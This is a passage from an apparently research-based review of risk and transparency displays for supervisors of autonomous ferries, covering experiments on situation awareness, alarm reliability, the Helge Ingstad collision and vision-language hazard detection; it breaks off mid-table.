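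In the experiment, more transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency, except that they still understood the system's reasoning well when the display gave more information. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in extending the approach to time-critical uses. That caution applies to the ferry's supervisor, who has a minute and a half before a close encounter.

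This is relatively strong evidence about whether the display helps people understand the system, because the participants were navigators and the experiment compared several versions of the display. It provides little evidence about whether the display helps people intervene, because the navigators interpreted the system's behaviour instead of correcting it, and the study's traffic situations left out weather and technical failures.

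Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) obtained a less clear result in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They used a standard method to measure awareness, pausing the simulation to ask participants questions such as where the other ships were and what they would do next. They also measured participants' satisfaction with the layers.

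Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but the layers improved only some levels of their awareness. Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decisions, and concluded that designers need to balance the amount of information against what a person can take in.

The preference and the passivity may have the same cause. If the screen simulates the next few minutes and shows the ferry passing behind the sailing boat, the supervisor no longer has to work out where the two will meet. This is convenient, but working it out might have led the supervisor to notice that the boat is turning. Passivity is the right response whenever the automation is right, so an observer has to know which plans were wrong to judge whether a supervisor was too passive.

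### Explaining why the system chose one manoeuvre

A contrastive explanation gives only the reason a system chose one manoeuvre instead of another, so it is shorter than a list of everything the system considered, which is slow to read. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display that generates contrastive explanations for a collision avoidance planner.

The planner tries many combinations of course and speed. It gives each one seven penalties, which cover collision risk, the collision regulations, departures from the planned course and speed, and abrupt changes. It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The display compares this choice with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down. For each comparison, the software finds the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage and expresses it in terms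 a navigator would recognise, such as the passing distance or a rule number.

Here is an invented example with three simplified costs:

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Keep the original route | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Departing from the plan | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 65 | 28 |

Lower collision risk is the turn's largest advantage in both comparisons, so the supervisor reads twice that the turn keeps the ferry farther from the other boat. The explanation omits that slowing down scored almost as well and would disturb the timetable less. By definition, the method leaves out every criterion on which the alternative does better, which keeps the message short but gives the supervisor only reasons to agree.

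Jose and colleagues tested the display with four experienced officers who held, or had held, senior deck certificates. Each officer watched four recorded encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, and wrote down whether to accept or decline the planned manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the video. Afterwards they answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10 and discussed the display.

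The officers liked the explanations, which they said helped them understand the system's reasoning. They also found seeing an alternative manoeuvre useful. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to decide, perhaps because it lacked the chart tools, radar functions and camera picture they normally have. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

The findings on workload are weaker. Jose and colleagues asked how the explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly, and inferred a higher workload from the answers. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations on demand, which fits the comments. But the study had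 only four participants, who watched a video they could pause, so it is a poor test of working under pressure.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision regulations. They may have understood the planner's proposals and still refused them, because the planner could not make a radio call. Explaining the planner's cost function could not have settled this disagreement, because the function did not include that option.

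Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are effective for supervision, a stronger claim than their data support. Every officer had the explanations, so the study cannot compare supervision with and without them. It also describes no deliberate errors, and the simulated planner knew the exact position of every vessel. Jose and colleagues caution that some of the enthusiasm may have come from the display's novelty.

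### When the automation gives wrong advice

In the clearest test of calibrated reliance, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) asked 131 undergraduates to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain altered the figures.

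A program recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the missions because the program had overlooked a condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. After each mission, the student learned whether the program's advice and their own decision had been right.

Every student did 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed only how much importance the program gave each factor. The high-transparency display added bar graphs of the program's calculations, the conditions it had taken into account, and the vehicle it rated better on each factor. If the program had left rain out of its calculations, the graph had no rain symbol.

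Half of the students also saw how confident the program was. The table below shows the average results for the other half, converted to missions out of 100.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Correct advice rejected (disuse) | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 18 |

The richer display raised the number of good decisions from 82 to 86, entirely because the students accepted correct advice more often. They caught no more errors than before, even though it now showed the evidence of each error.

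High transparency looked like a success on the other measures. In the same group, correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9, and average workload fell from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 10. Average trust rose from 2.3 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18 because the students accepted more of the correct advice and no more of the wrong advice. Bias moved from −0.23 to −0.40, meaning the students became more inclined to agree. A company that looked only at speed, workload, trust and sensitivity would buy the new display without learning that it did not reduce misuse.

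In the practice missions, before they received any advice, these students chose the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time and took about 14 seconds. With advice and the low-transparency display, they were right 82 per cent of the time and about two seconds faster. This comparison is rough, since the students were still learning during practice, but it shows why an experiment should also measure how well people perform without the automation.

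Other experiments with wrong advice had mixed results on whether transparency helps people catch it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a program whose top recommendation was wrong in three of eight missions. Their performance and trust improved as the display showed more of the program's reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes one in which people with a more transparent display accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and become worse at telling good advice from bad.

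How often people expect errors may explain part of the disagreement. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants beforehand how reliable the program advising them was. When people knew it made many mistakes, greater transparency helped them reject more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice. When they knew it was highly reliable, greater transparency did not reduce how often they accepted wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have examined the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

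This result is discouraging for ferries, because no company would put a ferry into service if its plans were wrong a quarter of the time. If a ferry's plan is wrong in one encounter out of 1,000 and the supervisor sees 20 encounters a day, an error comes up about once every 50 working days. In the other 999 encounters, checking the display makes no difference. The students met an error every four missions on average and learned the right answer each time, but a supervisor who stops a ferry may never find out whether the stop was necessary.

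### Showing how sure the automation is

Supervisors cannot check everything with equal care, so a display could show them when the automation's confidence is low. Tatasciore and colleagues tested such a display with the other half of their students. The program labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the students had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent.

The labels were accurate. The program was highly confident in 50 of every 100 missions and right in 45 of those. It was somewhat confident in the other 50 and right in 30. Even so, students with the labels did no better overall than students without them.

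| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |

The students did use the labels. When the label showed lower confidence, they took slightly longer, found the work harder and caught more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, so their sensitivity (their ability to tell correct advice from wrong) was about the same for both labels. High transparency did not help the students use the labels better, although Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low-confidence warning might prompt people to study the graphs.

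A label of this kind has limited value by itself. A person who accepted all the advice would be right in 75 missions out of 100. Rejecting everything marked "somewhat confident" would lower that to 65, because most of that advice was correct. The label can help a person decide which advice to check, but the person still has to work out which of it is wrong.

In a study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Those who also saw an up-to-date indication of the system's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw the system's confidence reported that they always went against low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, people used an automated aid to judge whether an image contained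 more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage did not help them use it better.

Earlier driving studies were more encouraging. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and showed one group how able the car was to keep driving. That group took control faster when needed, although they spent more time looking away from the road. In another simulator study that year, Beller and colleagues found that drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. Kunze and colleagues (2019) displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while drivers worked on a visual search task. The drivers took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse on the search task.

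In the two older experiments, drivers who could see the car's uncertainty responded better when the automation needed help. Seeing the uncertainty lowered drivers' trust in the car in Helldin's experiment and raised it in Beller's, so the direction of the change in trust would not have predicted the improvement.

The driving results and the student results may both be right, because the tasks differ. The students were already looking at every recommendation, so they did not need a label to get their attention. The drivers were busy with something else, and a display of uncertainty could bring their attention back to the road in time. A supervisor who watches four ferries is more like the drivers. If so, a confidence display would help the supervisor much more in choosing which ferry to look at than in judging that ferry's plan. Experiments with simulated cars and missions are not enough to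 confirm this.

### Evidence from professional crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports that licensed crews supervised both simple and complex automation across three studies in full simulators of a nuclear plant.

The first two studies concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and the crews also heard spoken messages about it. The crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, completed more of their tasks and rated their workload lower. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second study, where the messages covered both which equipment had failed and why.

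In the third study, a single automated agent ran the plant's start-up, and extra displays showed what it had done and was doing. Crews with these displays completed no more of their tasks than crews without them, and their workload and awareness were about the same. They also detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's information less often.

The third study is the closest to supervising a ferry, because one agent was in charge and the crew watched it. The screen about the agent may have drawn the crew's attention away from the plant, which could explain the result. In the first two studies, much of the new information appeared beside the equipment it described, so the crew could take in both at once. A separate risk gauge could similarly draw a supervisor's attention away from the water. Placing the reading beside the vessel on the chart might avoid this.

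Across the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the results for each measure look like this:

| Measure | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Nine experiments measured it; some found an improvement and others no effect |
| Workload | Only two found an increase; most others found no change or a decrease |
| Performance | Generally better when people responded to proposals or supervised component-level automation; little or no gain in several monitoring tasks |

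The results can depend on how experimenters measure awareness. In one of these studies, transparency improved awareness as measured by questions about the situation, but participants' ratings of their own awareness showed no effect. Such ratings may reflect how confident people feel.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people from outside the profession, mostly students or local residents. As with the chart-reading studies, the results may not carry over to trained supervisors.

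### How much of the maritime work is tested

None of the 17 experiments was about ships, and over half were military. Van de Merwe and colleagues found them by searching three databases in January 2021 and screening more than 1,500 articles. The maritime experiments with navigators described above came later.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, but that count can give a misleading impression of how much researchers have tested. The reviewers found 213 records and removed 98 duplicates and 15 irrelevant ones. A study qualified if it dealt with at least one topic from a list that included remote operation, trust, interfaces, safety validation and governance. A paper about regulation could therefore count, as could a drawing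 of a new screen that nobody had used. The total reflects interest in the subject but doesn't show how many risk displays have been tested in experiments.

Zhang and colleagues recommend several such displays, including chart symbols for the distance and time of the closest approach, heat maps that show how robust a plan is, and screens that trace each manoeuvre to a collision regulation. They also propose software that estimates the supervisor's mental state and adjusts the explanations to it. These designs are reasonable to try, but a recommendation in a review doesn't give a buyer grounds to treat risk bars or heat maps as proven. That would require comparing supervisors who have the display with supervisors who do not.

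Research on risk displays for automatic position-keeping is at a similar stage. Ships that drill or lay pipes often use dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the thrusters to hold the ship in place. The operator watches screens through long quiet periods and may have only seconds to act when the ship starts to drift. Common difficulties include unexpected mode changes, floods of alarms and important information hidden behind other screens. Drawing on interviews and observation, designers have proposed risk displays that they expect will help operators notice hazards sooner. The proposals identify a real need, but the expected benefit is based on an analysis of the job rather than a measured improvement.

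Good experiments are scarce partly because automation errors have to be rare to be realistic. Suppose 68 navigators each supervise 20 encounters, and half the navigators have a risk display. If the automation is wrong in two encounters per navigator, each group faces 68 errors. If the group without the display catches 49 and the group with it catches 58, the display appears to have raised the success rate from 72 to 85 per cent. That difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with twice as many navigators as van de Merwe and colleagues had.

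## What happens when the display is wrong?

In most experiments on transparency, the automation made the mistakes and the display accurately described the automation's reasoning. A real display can also be wrong. The most dangerous error is a green status on a ferry heading for an accident, because a supervisor who has become passive has no reason to look more closely.

### How a dangerous situation can look green

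The risk model behind the display may leave out a kind of hazard. Suppose a ferry is about to pass 20 metres from a small buoy with a blue and white flag, which means that divers are in the water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary collision avoidance software tracks objects without interpreting such signs. The software correctly calculates that the ferry will miss the buoy, so the display stays green while the ferry heads towards the divers. Ingrid Utne similarly criticises systems that measure risk by the distance between vessels, because ships also run aground, catch fire and capsize (*Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, Norwegian SciTech News). A display based only on distance would show green for a ship that is on fire if no other vessels were nearby.

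A model that includes collisions still needs data on what is in the water. A wooden rowing boat reflects radar poorly and usually has no transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio system through which ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed. If the camera software misses the boat too, the model calculates the risk as if the boat were not there.

The display may also be using an old reading. If the radar feed freezes for 40 seconds, a boat moving at three metres per second will be 120 metres from its position on the screen. A green risk rating may have been correct when the software last calculated it but be wrong now.

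Finally, the software may have complete, current data but estimate a probability badly. Suppose a sailing boat has a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning into the ferry's path, and the model assumes that the ferry then fails to avoid it 1 time in 100. The calculated chance of a collision is 1 in 200,000, which is shown as green if the limit is 1 in 100,000. If the ferry really fails 1 time in 10 in choppy water, the actual chance is 1 in 20,000, or five times the limit.

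### Shared failure

A display that uses the same sensors and model as the ferry cannot warn of anything the ferry has missed. Suppose the ferry's software fails to detect 1 boat in 100. For each missed boat, the ferry does not give way, the display shows green, and the supervisor may take the green display as confirmation that the ferry is right.

A separate sensor can help, though heavy rain can impair both it and the ferry's system. The ferry's system misses a boat once in 100 encounters. If a radar on shore misses 5 per cent of boats, and its misses are unrelated to the ferry's, both miss the same boat only once in 2,000 encounters. But if half of the ferry's misses happen in heavy rain, when the shore radar misses 40 per cent of boats, both miss the same boat about once in 440 encounters. That is still far less often than the ferry's system alone misses a boat, but over four times as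 often as if the misses were unrelated.

A second sensor also adds false alarms, and the supervisor has to decide which system to trust when they disagree. The shore radar would not help with the divers either, because it would detect only a buoy.

The other remedy is a "not assessed" status, which replaces green when the software lacks the information to judge. A 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships has a related requirement. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the system must detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for, enter a prepared fallback state and notify the operator.

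| Cause of the false green | Does an independent sensor help? | Does "not assessed" help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the hazard | Only if its software can recognise the hazard | Only if something detects that the scene is unusual |
| The sensors miss the hazard | Yes, if it works when the others fail | Only where the software knows that its view is poor |
| The reading is old | Yes, if its data arrive by another route | Yes |
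| A probability is wrong | No | Only in conditions that the designers know they have not tested |

Marking old data "not assessed" works best, but the label can appear too often to be useful. If a reading depends on six inputs and each is missing 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the display is grey ("not assessed") 11 per cent of the time. Supervisors would soon learn to keep working when the display is grey. The designer can reduce this problem by showing grey only when a missing input could change the colour, and by naming that input, for example "not assessed: radar".

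### False-alarm arithmetic

Designers can avoid some false greens by making the display turn red more readily, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose danger occurs in 1 hour out of 1,000, and the display turns red in 95 per cent of dangerous hours and 1 per cent of safe ones.

In 100,000 hours, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The display is red in 95 of the dangerous hours and 999 of the safe ones. The share of red hours that are dangerous is therefore:

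95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087, or about 9 per cent

If about one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, a display that is right 95 per cent of the time in danger and 99 per cent of the time in safety is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it turns red. This happens because 1 per cent of the safe hours is still far more than all the dangerous hours.

With a stricter limit, the display turns red at a lower risk. The table compares three limits, but the detection rates for the looser and stricter ones are invented.

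| Limit | Dangerous hours shown as red | Safe hours shown as red | Share of red hours that are dangerous | Dangerous hours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80 | 100 | 44% | 20 |
| Original | 95 | 999 | 9% | 5 |
| Stricter | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 1 |

*Per 100,000 hours.*

The stricter limit catches four more dangerous hours than the original but adds 3,996 false alarms, or 999 for each extra hour caught. If a supervisor needs two minutes to check an alarm, catching each extra dangerous hour takes about 33 hours of work. That may be worth it to prevent a drowning, but only if the supervisor still checks carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

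Moving the limit reduces either false alarms or missed dangers, but increases the other. Better information can reduce false alarms without causing the display to miss more dangers. If a new sensor cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and the display still caught 95 per cent of dangerous hours, almost half of the hours marked red would be dangerous.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

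According to Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, people who receive many false alarms either start to ignore alarms or, if they have other information, check every one. Ignoring alarms harms safety, and checking them all takes time from other work.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) separates two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance is how readily a person responds when the alarm sounds, and reliance is how readily the person attends to other things while it is silent. A sensitive alarm tends to produce low compliance, because most of its alarms are false, and high reliance, because it rarely misses anything. The share of false alarms is higher when hazards are rare, and may be well over half in some air traffic control systems that warn of possible collisions.

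An alarm that misses events should make people watch the raw data more, which takes effort. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, had participants monitor a system while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm, and four groups had alarms with different reliabilities. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a flight simulation by the same team, the reliabilities ranged from about 69 to 94 per cent. All four groups with alarms monitored the system better than the group without one, but the group with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into watching and did worse on another task. An imperfect alarm can therefore be useful if the person knows that silence does not guarantee safety and has time to keep checking the raw data.

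A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows how likely an alert is to be true. In the example above, the display could turn red only past the looser limit, and amber between the original and looser limits. Of the 180 red hours, 80 would be dangerous, compared with 15 of the 914 amber hours. The display would miss the same five dangerous hours as before, but the supervisor could stop other work for red and take a quick look for amber.

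Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants also worked on a second task. Only some participants could check the raw data behind an alert. People with graded alarms reported more trust, followed the alerts more often and did better on both tasks. Being able to check the data improved responses to alerts with either kind of alarm, but checking made people worse at the second task only when they had the ordinary alarm.

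The benefit may depend on how many alerts fall into each grade and how long a check takes. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey examined this in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. In the ferry example, five out of six alerts are amber, so the workload depends mostly on how quickly the supervisor can dismiss each one. A camera picture beside the alert would help more than a separate screen that takes a minute to find.

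People may respond less often to an alarm simply because it is less often true, not because they trust it less. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, note that research had failed to confirm that reliability affects behaviour through trust. If trust is not the cause, supervisors would respond to more alarms if there were fewer false ones, and reassuring them would help less.

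In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* (2019), participants made too little use of an alarm that was good at distinguishing danger from safety. Feedback led them to use it more and make better decisions with it. They also used a poor alarm, even when they received feedback. A company therefore cannot count on supervisors to discover that a display is poor and ignore it.

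These were laboratory tasks with frequent alerts. With the original limit, a supervisor who watches one ferry for 1,600 hours a year would see only about 17 or 18 red hours, and one or two of those would be dangerous. Learning from experience how reliable the display is could take years, so the company has to tell supervisors how reliable it is.

### The Helge Ingstad collision

Nuisance alarms helped create the conditions for the collision between the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad and the tanker Sola TS on 8 November 2018. People were steering both ships, so the case is evidence about monitoring displays, not about autonomy.

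Operators at Fedje, a traffic centre on the Norwegian coast, use radar and AIS to monitor the area the ships were in. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the frigate was receiving AIS signals but not sending any. The centre's screens showed it as an echo without a name, course or speed. To get its course and speed, the operator had to plot it by selecting the echo so that the software would follow it.

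| Time | Events at the traffic centre |
|---|---|
| 02:38 | The frigate's officer phones to say that it will enter the area. The operator logs the call and sees an echo on an overview screen. |
| 02:50 | The frigate enters the area. The operator forgets to plot it. |
| 03:45 | The tanker's pilot reports leaving an oil terminal. The operator zooms in on the terminal, which leaves the frigate, 5.8 nautical miles to the north, outside the picture. |
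| 03:58 | The pilot asks which ship is approaching. The operator cannot identify it, plots the echo and sees the danger of a collision. |
| About 04:00 | The operator remembers the frigate and names it. The pilot calls the frigate. |
| 04:01 | The ships collide. |

The centre's software could automatically plot ships without AIS inside a chosen zone and raise warnings about them. The Norwegian Coastal Administration, which runs the centre, did not use these functions. The first of its centres to adopt the software had tested the functions and found them poorly suited to traffic work. After the accident, the agency began working with the supplier to improve them.

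The frigate had a similar gap. Its crew normally switched off automatic detection near the coast because it produced many pointless alarms. The system then warned only about ships the crew had chosen to track. The officers thought the tanker's bright deck lights belonged to a stationary object near the shore, so they did not track the tanker and got no warning about it. In the last five minutes, the crew acknowledged five alarms about other ships on the opposite side. Accident Investigation Board Norway thinks these alarms probably drew their attention away from the tanker.

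The frigate appeared on the centre's radar, and the tanker very probably appeared on the frigate's, but the software calculated the danger only for echoes that someone had selected. A modern risk display that used the same list of tracked ships would also have stayed green. A "not assessed" mark beside each untracked echo would have made the gap visible, but radar also picks up rocks and waves, and marking those would bring back the clutter that made crews switch automatic detection off.

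Even a correct symbol could have misled the operator. The centre had been able to receive encrypted AIS from naval ships since 2015, but the Navy had no procedure for using it there, apparently in part because of a mistaken belief that the centre lacked the right key. The screen showed encrypted and open signals with the same symbol, so an operator who saw the frigate's encrypted signal might have assumed that the tanker could see it too.

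An earlier warning might have prevented the collision. The investigators calculated that the frigate could still have avoided it by turning hard to starboard 38 seconds beforehand. But its officer would first have had to understand that the lights belonged to a moving ship, and the pilot's call about a minute before the collision did not make that clear. The display was not the only weak point ashore either, because the operator was on a first night shift after a long break and had been awake since the previous morning.

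Utne believes that better decision support could have made these misunderstandings less likely, as long as people use it and find it easy to use. These conditions matter at least as much as the technology here, because the ship and the traffic centre both already had automatic functions that nobody was using.

### Detecting hazards outside the usual categories

Software with fixed object categories may classify a diver's flag as a buoy or miss it entirely. Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words, recognise such hazards. Their system, Semantic Lookout, is meant for the time between an alert and a human takeover. It draws up to 15 short paths over the open water in a camera image, and the model chooses a path or has the vessel hold its position. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

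The test set had 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The pictures of flags and people were real, but Christensen and colleagues used an AI image editor to add the fires and warning signs to real photographs.

Each model described the hazard, its implications and a safe response. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with answers written by people and gave a score from 0 to 1. Naming the hazard counted for half the score, and the implications and the response for a quarter each.

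| Model | Average score | Delay | Distance covered at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 5.7 seconds | 17 metres |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7.1 seconds | 21 metres |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.87 | 30 seconds | 90 metres |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59 seconds | 178 metres |

The fast models are the better choice for a ferry because waiting another 20 seconds or more gains very little. The model's delay also adds to the time a person needs to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. With a 30-second model, at least 50 of the ferry supervisor's 90 seconds would pass before a person had control.

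The models were weakest in the cases that matter most, which the averages don't show. Across all the models, 64 per cent of the answers about diver's flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 30 per cent for people in the water, 12 per cent for signs and 1 per cent for fires. The models often misidentified a flag or a distant swimmer as a buoy. Some answers that missed the hazard still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so a supervisor might not notice the error.

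The two kinds of edited scene were the easiest. Flames and large signs are conspicuous, but the editing may also have made them easier to recognise than real ones. GPT-5 also marked answers from its own model family. It was not told which company's model had written each answer, but it could still have favoured wording like its own.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each picture. The best model, run three times with a majority vote, chose an acceptable path in 68 per cent of scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45 per cent, and always going to starboard in 50 per cent. With only 40 scenes, the model's real advantage could be much smaller. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, although in some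 scenes it ended slightly closer.

Christensen and colleagues then made five runs in a Norwegian harbour with a five-metre research vessel and a diver's flag on a blue buoy. The model took about 30 seconds to respond. All five participants in the control room recognised the hazard at least partly, took over and brought the vessel safely to a dock. They found the model's explanation too long and wanted the important information on the camera picture. A person raised the alert by hand in every run, so the trial tested the response and the handover but not whether the system would detect the flag by itself.

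A separate test covered automatic alerts. A vision-language model described each picture in a sentence, and software raised an alert if that sentence was too different from all the descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. The software detected all ten edited hazards and raised false alerts for about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary pictures.

Detecting ten out of ten hazards is weak evidence of near-perfect detection, since a system that catches only 74 per cent of such hazards would get the same result in about one in 20 tests. The false alerts are a more immediate problem. At one picture every two seconds, a 4 per cent false-alert rate would produce 72 false alerts an hour, although many would come in bunches because successive pictures look alike. The software would need to combine several pictures before alerting anyone.

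This approach gives the supervisor a second interpretation of the scene, but not an independent view if it uses the ferry's own camera. Christensen and colleagues did not test it at night or in glare, rain or spray, when the ferry's ordinary camera software is also likely to struggle.

### Why a displayed probability is hard to check

Suppose a display gives a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 for each encounter. To check this, a company has to compare it with what happens, but collisions are too rare. If the true probability is p, the chance of n encounters without a collision is:

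(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A record of n encounters without a collision is convincing evidence that the risk per encounter is no higher than p if such a record would be unlikely at that risk. With the usual threshold of 5 per cent, n times p has to be about 3, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 encounters without a collision. A ferry with 20 encounters a day would take 41 years to collect them. Twenty ferries could do it in two years, but only if they operate in similar conditions and the software does not change much.

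One collision would not prove the display wrong either. Even if the risk really is 1 in 100,000 per encounter, a ferry with 7,300 encounters a year has a 7 per cent chance of a collision in its first year.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than collisions do. Suppose the display gives a 10 per cent chance that two boats will pass within 30 metres of each other in each of 400 encounters. If the forecasts are right, about 40 encounters should end in a close pass, and the count should usually fall between 28 and 52. If the company counts 80, the forecasts are too low.

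But near misses test only how well the model predicts movement, not how often a close pass becomes a collision. The record of near misses may look the same whether one close pass in 1,000 ends in a collision or one in 100, a tenfold difference in risk. A record from the ferry's own sensors also leaves out any boat they failed to detect.

When a supervisor successfully acts on a warning, it becomes harder to tell afterward whether the warning was right. If the display turns red as another boat approaches and the supervisor stops the ferry, there is no collision, and the warning may look like a false alarm. The ferry company can simulate what would have happened without the stop, but the result depends on what it assumes the other boat would have done.

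Simulation can produce a million encounters, including rare combinations such as fog, a failed radar and a boat that turns without warning. It can show whether the software ranks dangerous encounters above safe ones and responds correctly to known faults. Hartsell and colleagues used simulation to compare estimated and actual collision rates for their simulated car. Simulation results apply to real water only if the simulated boats and sensors behave like real ones. Designers who forget divers in the risk model will probably leave them out of the simulator too.

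Trials on the water can replace some of these assumptions. For example, a company can tow a dummy rowing boat across the ferry's route 200 times, in different weather, and count how often the sensors miss it. Five misses would suggest a miss rate of about 2.5 per cent, with a plausible range from about 1 to 6 per cent. This estimate could replace an expert's guess for one of the numbers the display uses to calculate the probability of a collision.

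## How are risk displays designed and approved for control rooms with several vehicles?

When one supervisor watches several ferries, the display has to rank the ferries and show why one needs attention, early enough for the supervisor to act. An accurate risk reading for each ferry is not enough, because the others keep moving while the supervisor deals with one.

### How many vehicles can one person watch?

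MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, produced an early estimate of how many ships one operator could supervise. Porathe (2022), who helped to plan the project's control centre, describes it in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*. The centre would handle about 100 ships from three control rooms, each with six operators. On the open ocean, each operator would supervise about six ships, checking each one for ten minutes every hour. Operators would have fewer ships in busier waters.

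The number six came from dividing an hour into ten-minute visits rather than from measuring what people can manage. Unless an alarm sounded, a problem that began just after a visit could go unseen for 50 minutes, in which time a ship at 10 knots covers more than eight nautical miles. That delay may be acceptable on an empty ocean, but a harbour ferry could make several crossings between visits, so its supervisor depends much more on alarms.

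There are few experiments on the subject. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, found only eight studies that met their criteria for a review of human factors in maritime automation. In one, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people take over simulated autonomous vessels and hand them back. They performed worse when they supervised several vessels, had little time to react or had no decision support. Navigators and gamers did about equally well. Longer monitoring made people more bored but hardly affected their performance.

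In another study in the review, Li and colleagues had one person manage two vessels. Experienced operators found the work less demanding than beginners did but took longer, apparently because they were more cautious. A company therefore can't assume that its most experienced supervisors will respond fastest. Neither experiment shows how many vessels one person can safely manage.

When a supervisor takes on more ferries, overlapping calls for help increase faster than the number of ferries. Suppose each ferry needs help once every four hours, at random times, for three minutes. With five ferries, the supervisor gets ten calls in an eight-hour shift, each with a 5 per cent chance that another will arrive before it ends, or about one overlap every two shifts. With ten ferries, there are 20 calls, each with an 11 per cent chance, or about two overlaps per shift. Doubling the number of ferries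 in this example roughly quadruples the overlaps. In practice, calls also bunch together because fog or a failing radio network affects every ferry at once.

### A time budget for one intervention

Suppose a ferry and a sailing boat will meet in 90 seconds. The table shows invented times for each step of an intervention, for a supervisor already looking at that ferry and for one busy with another ferry.

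| Step | Already looking at this ferry | Busy with another ferry |
|---|---|---|
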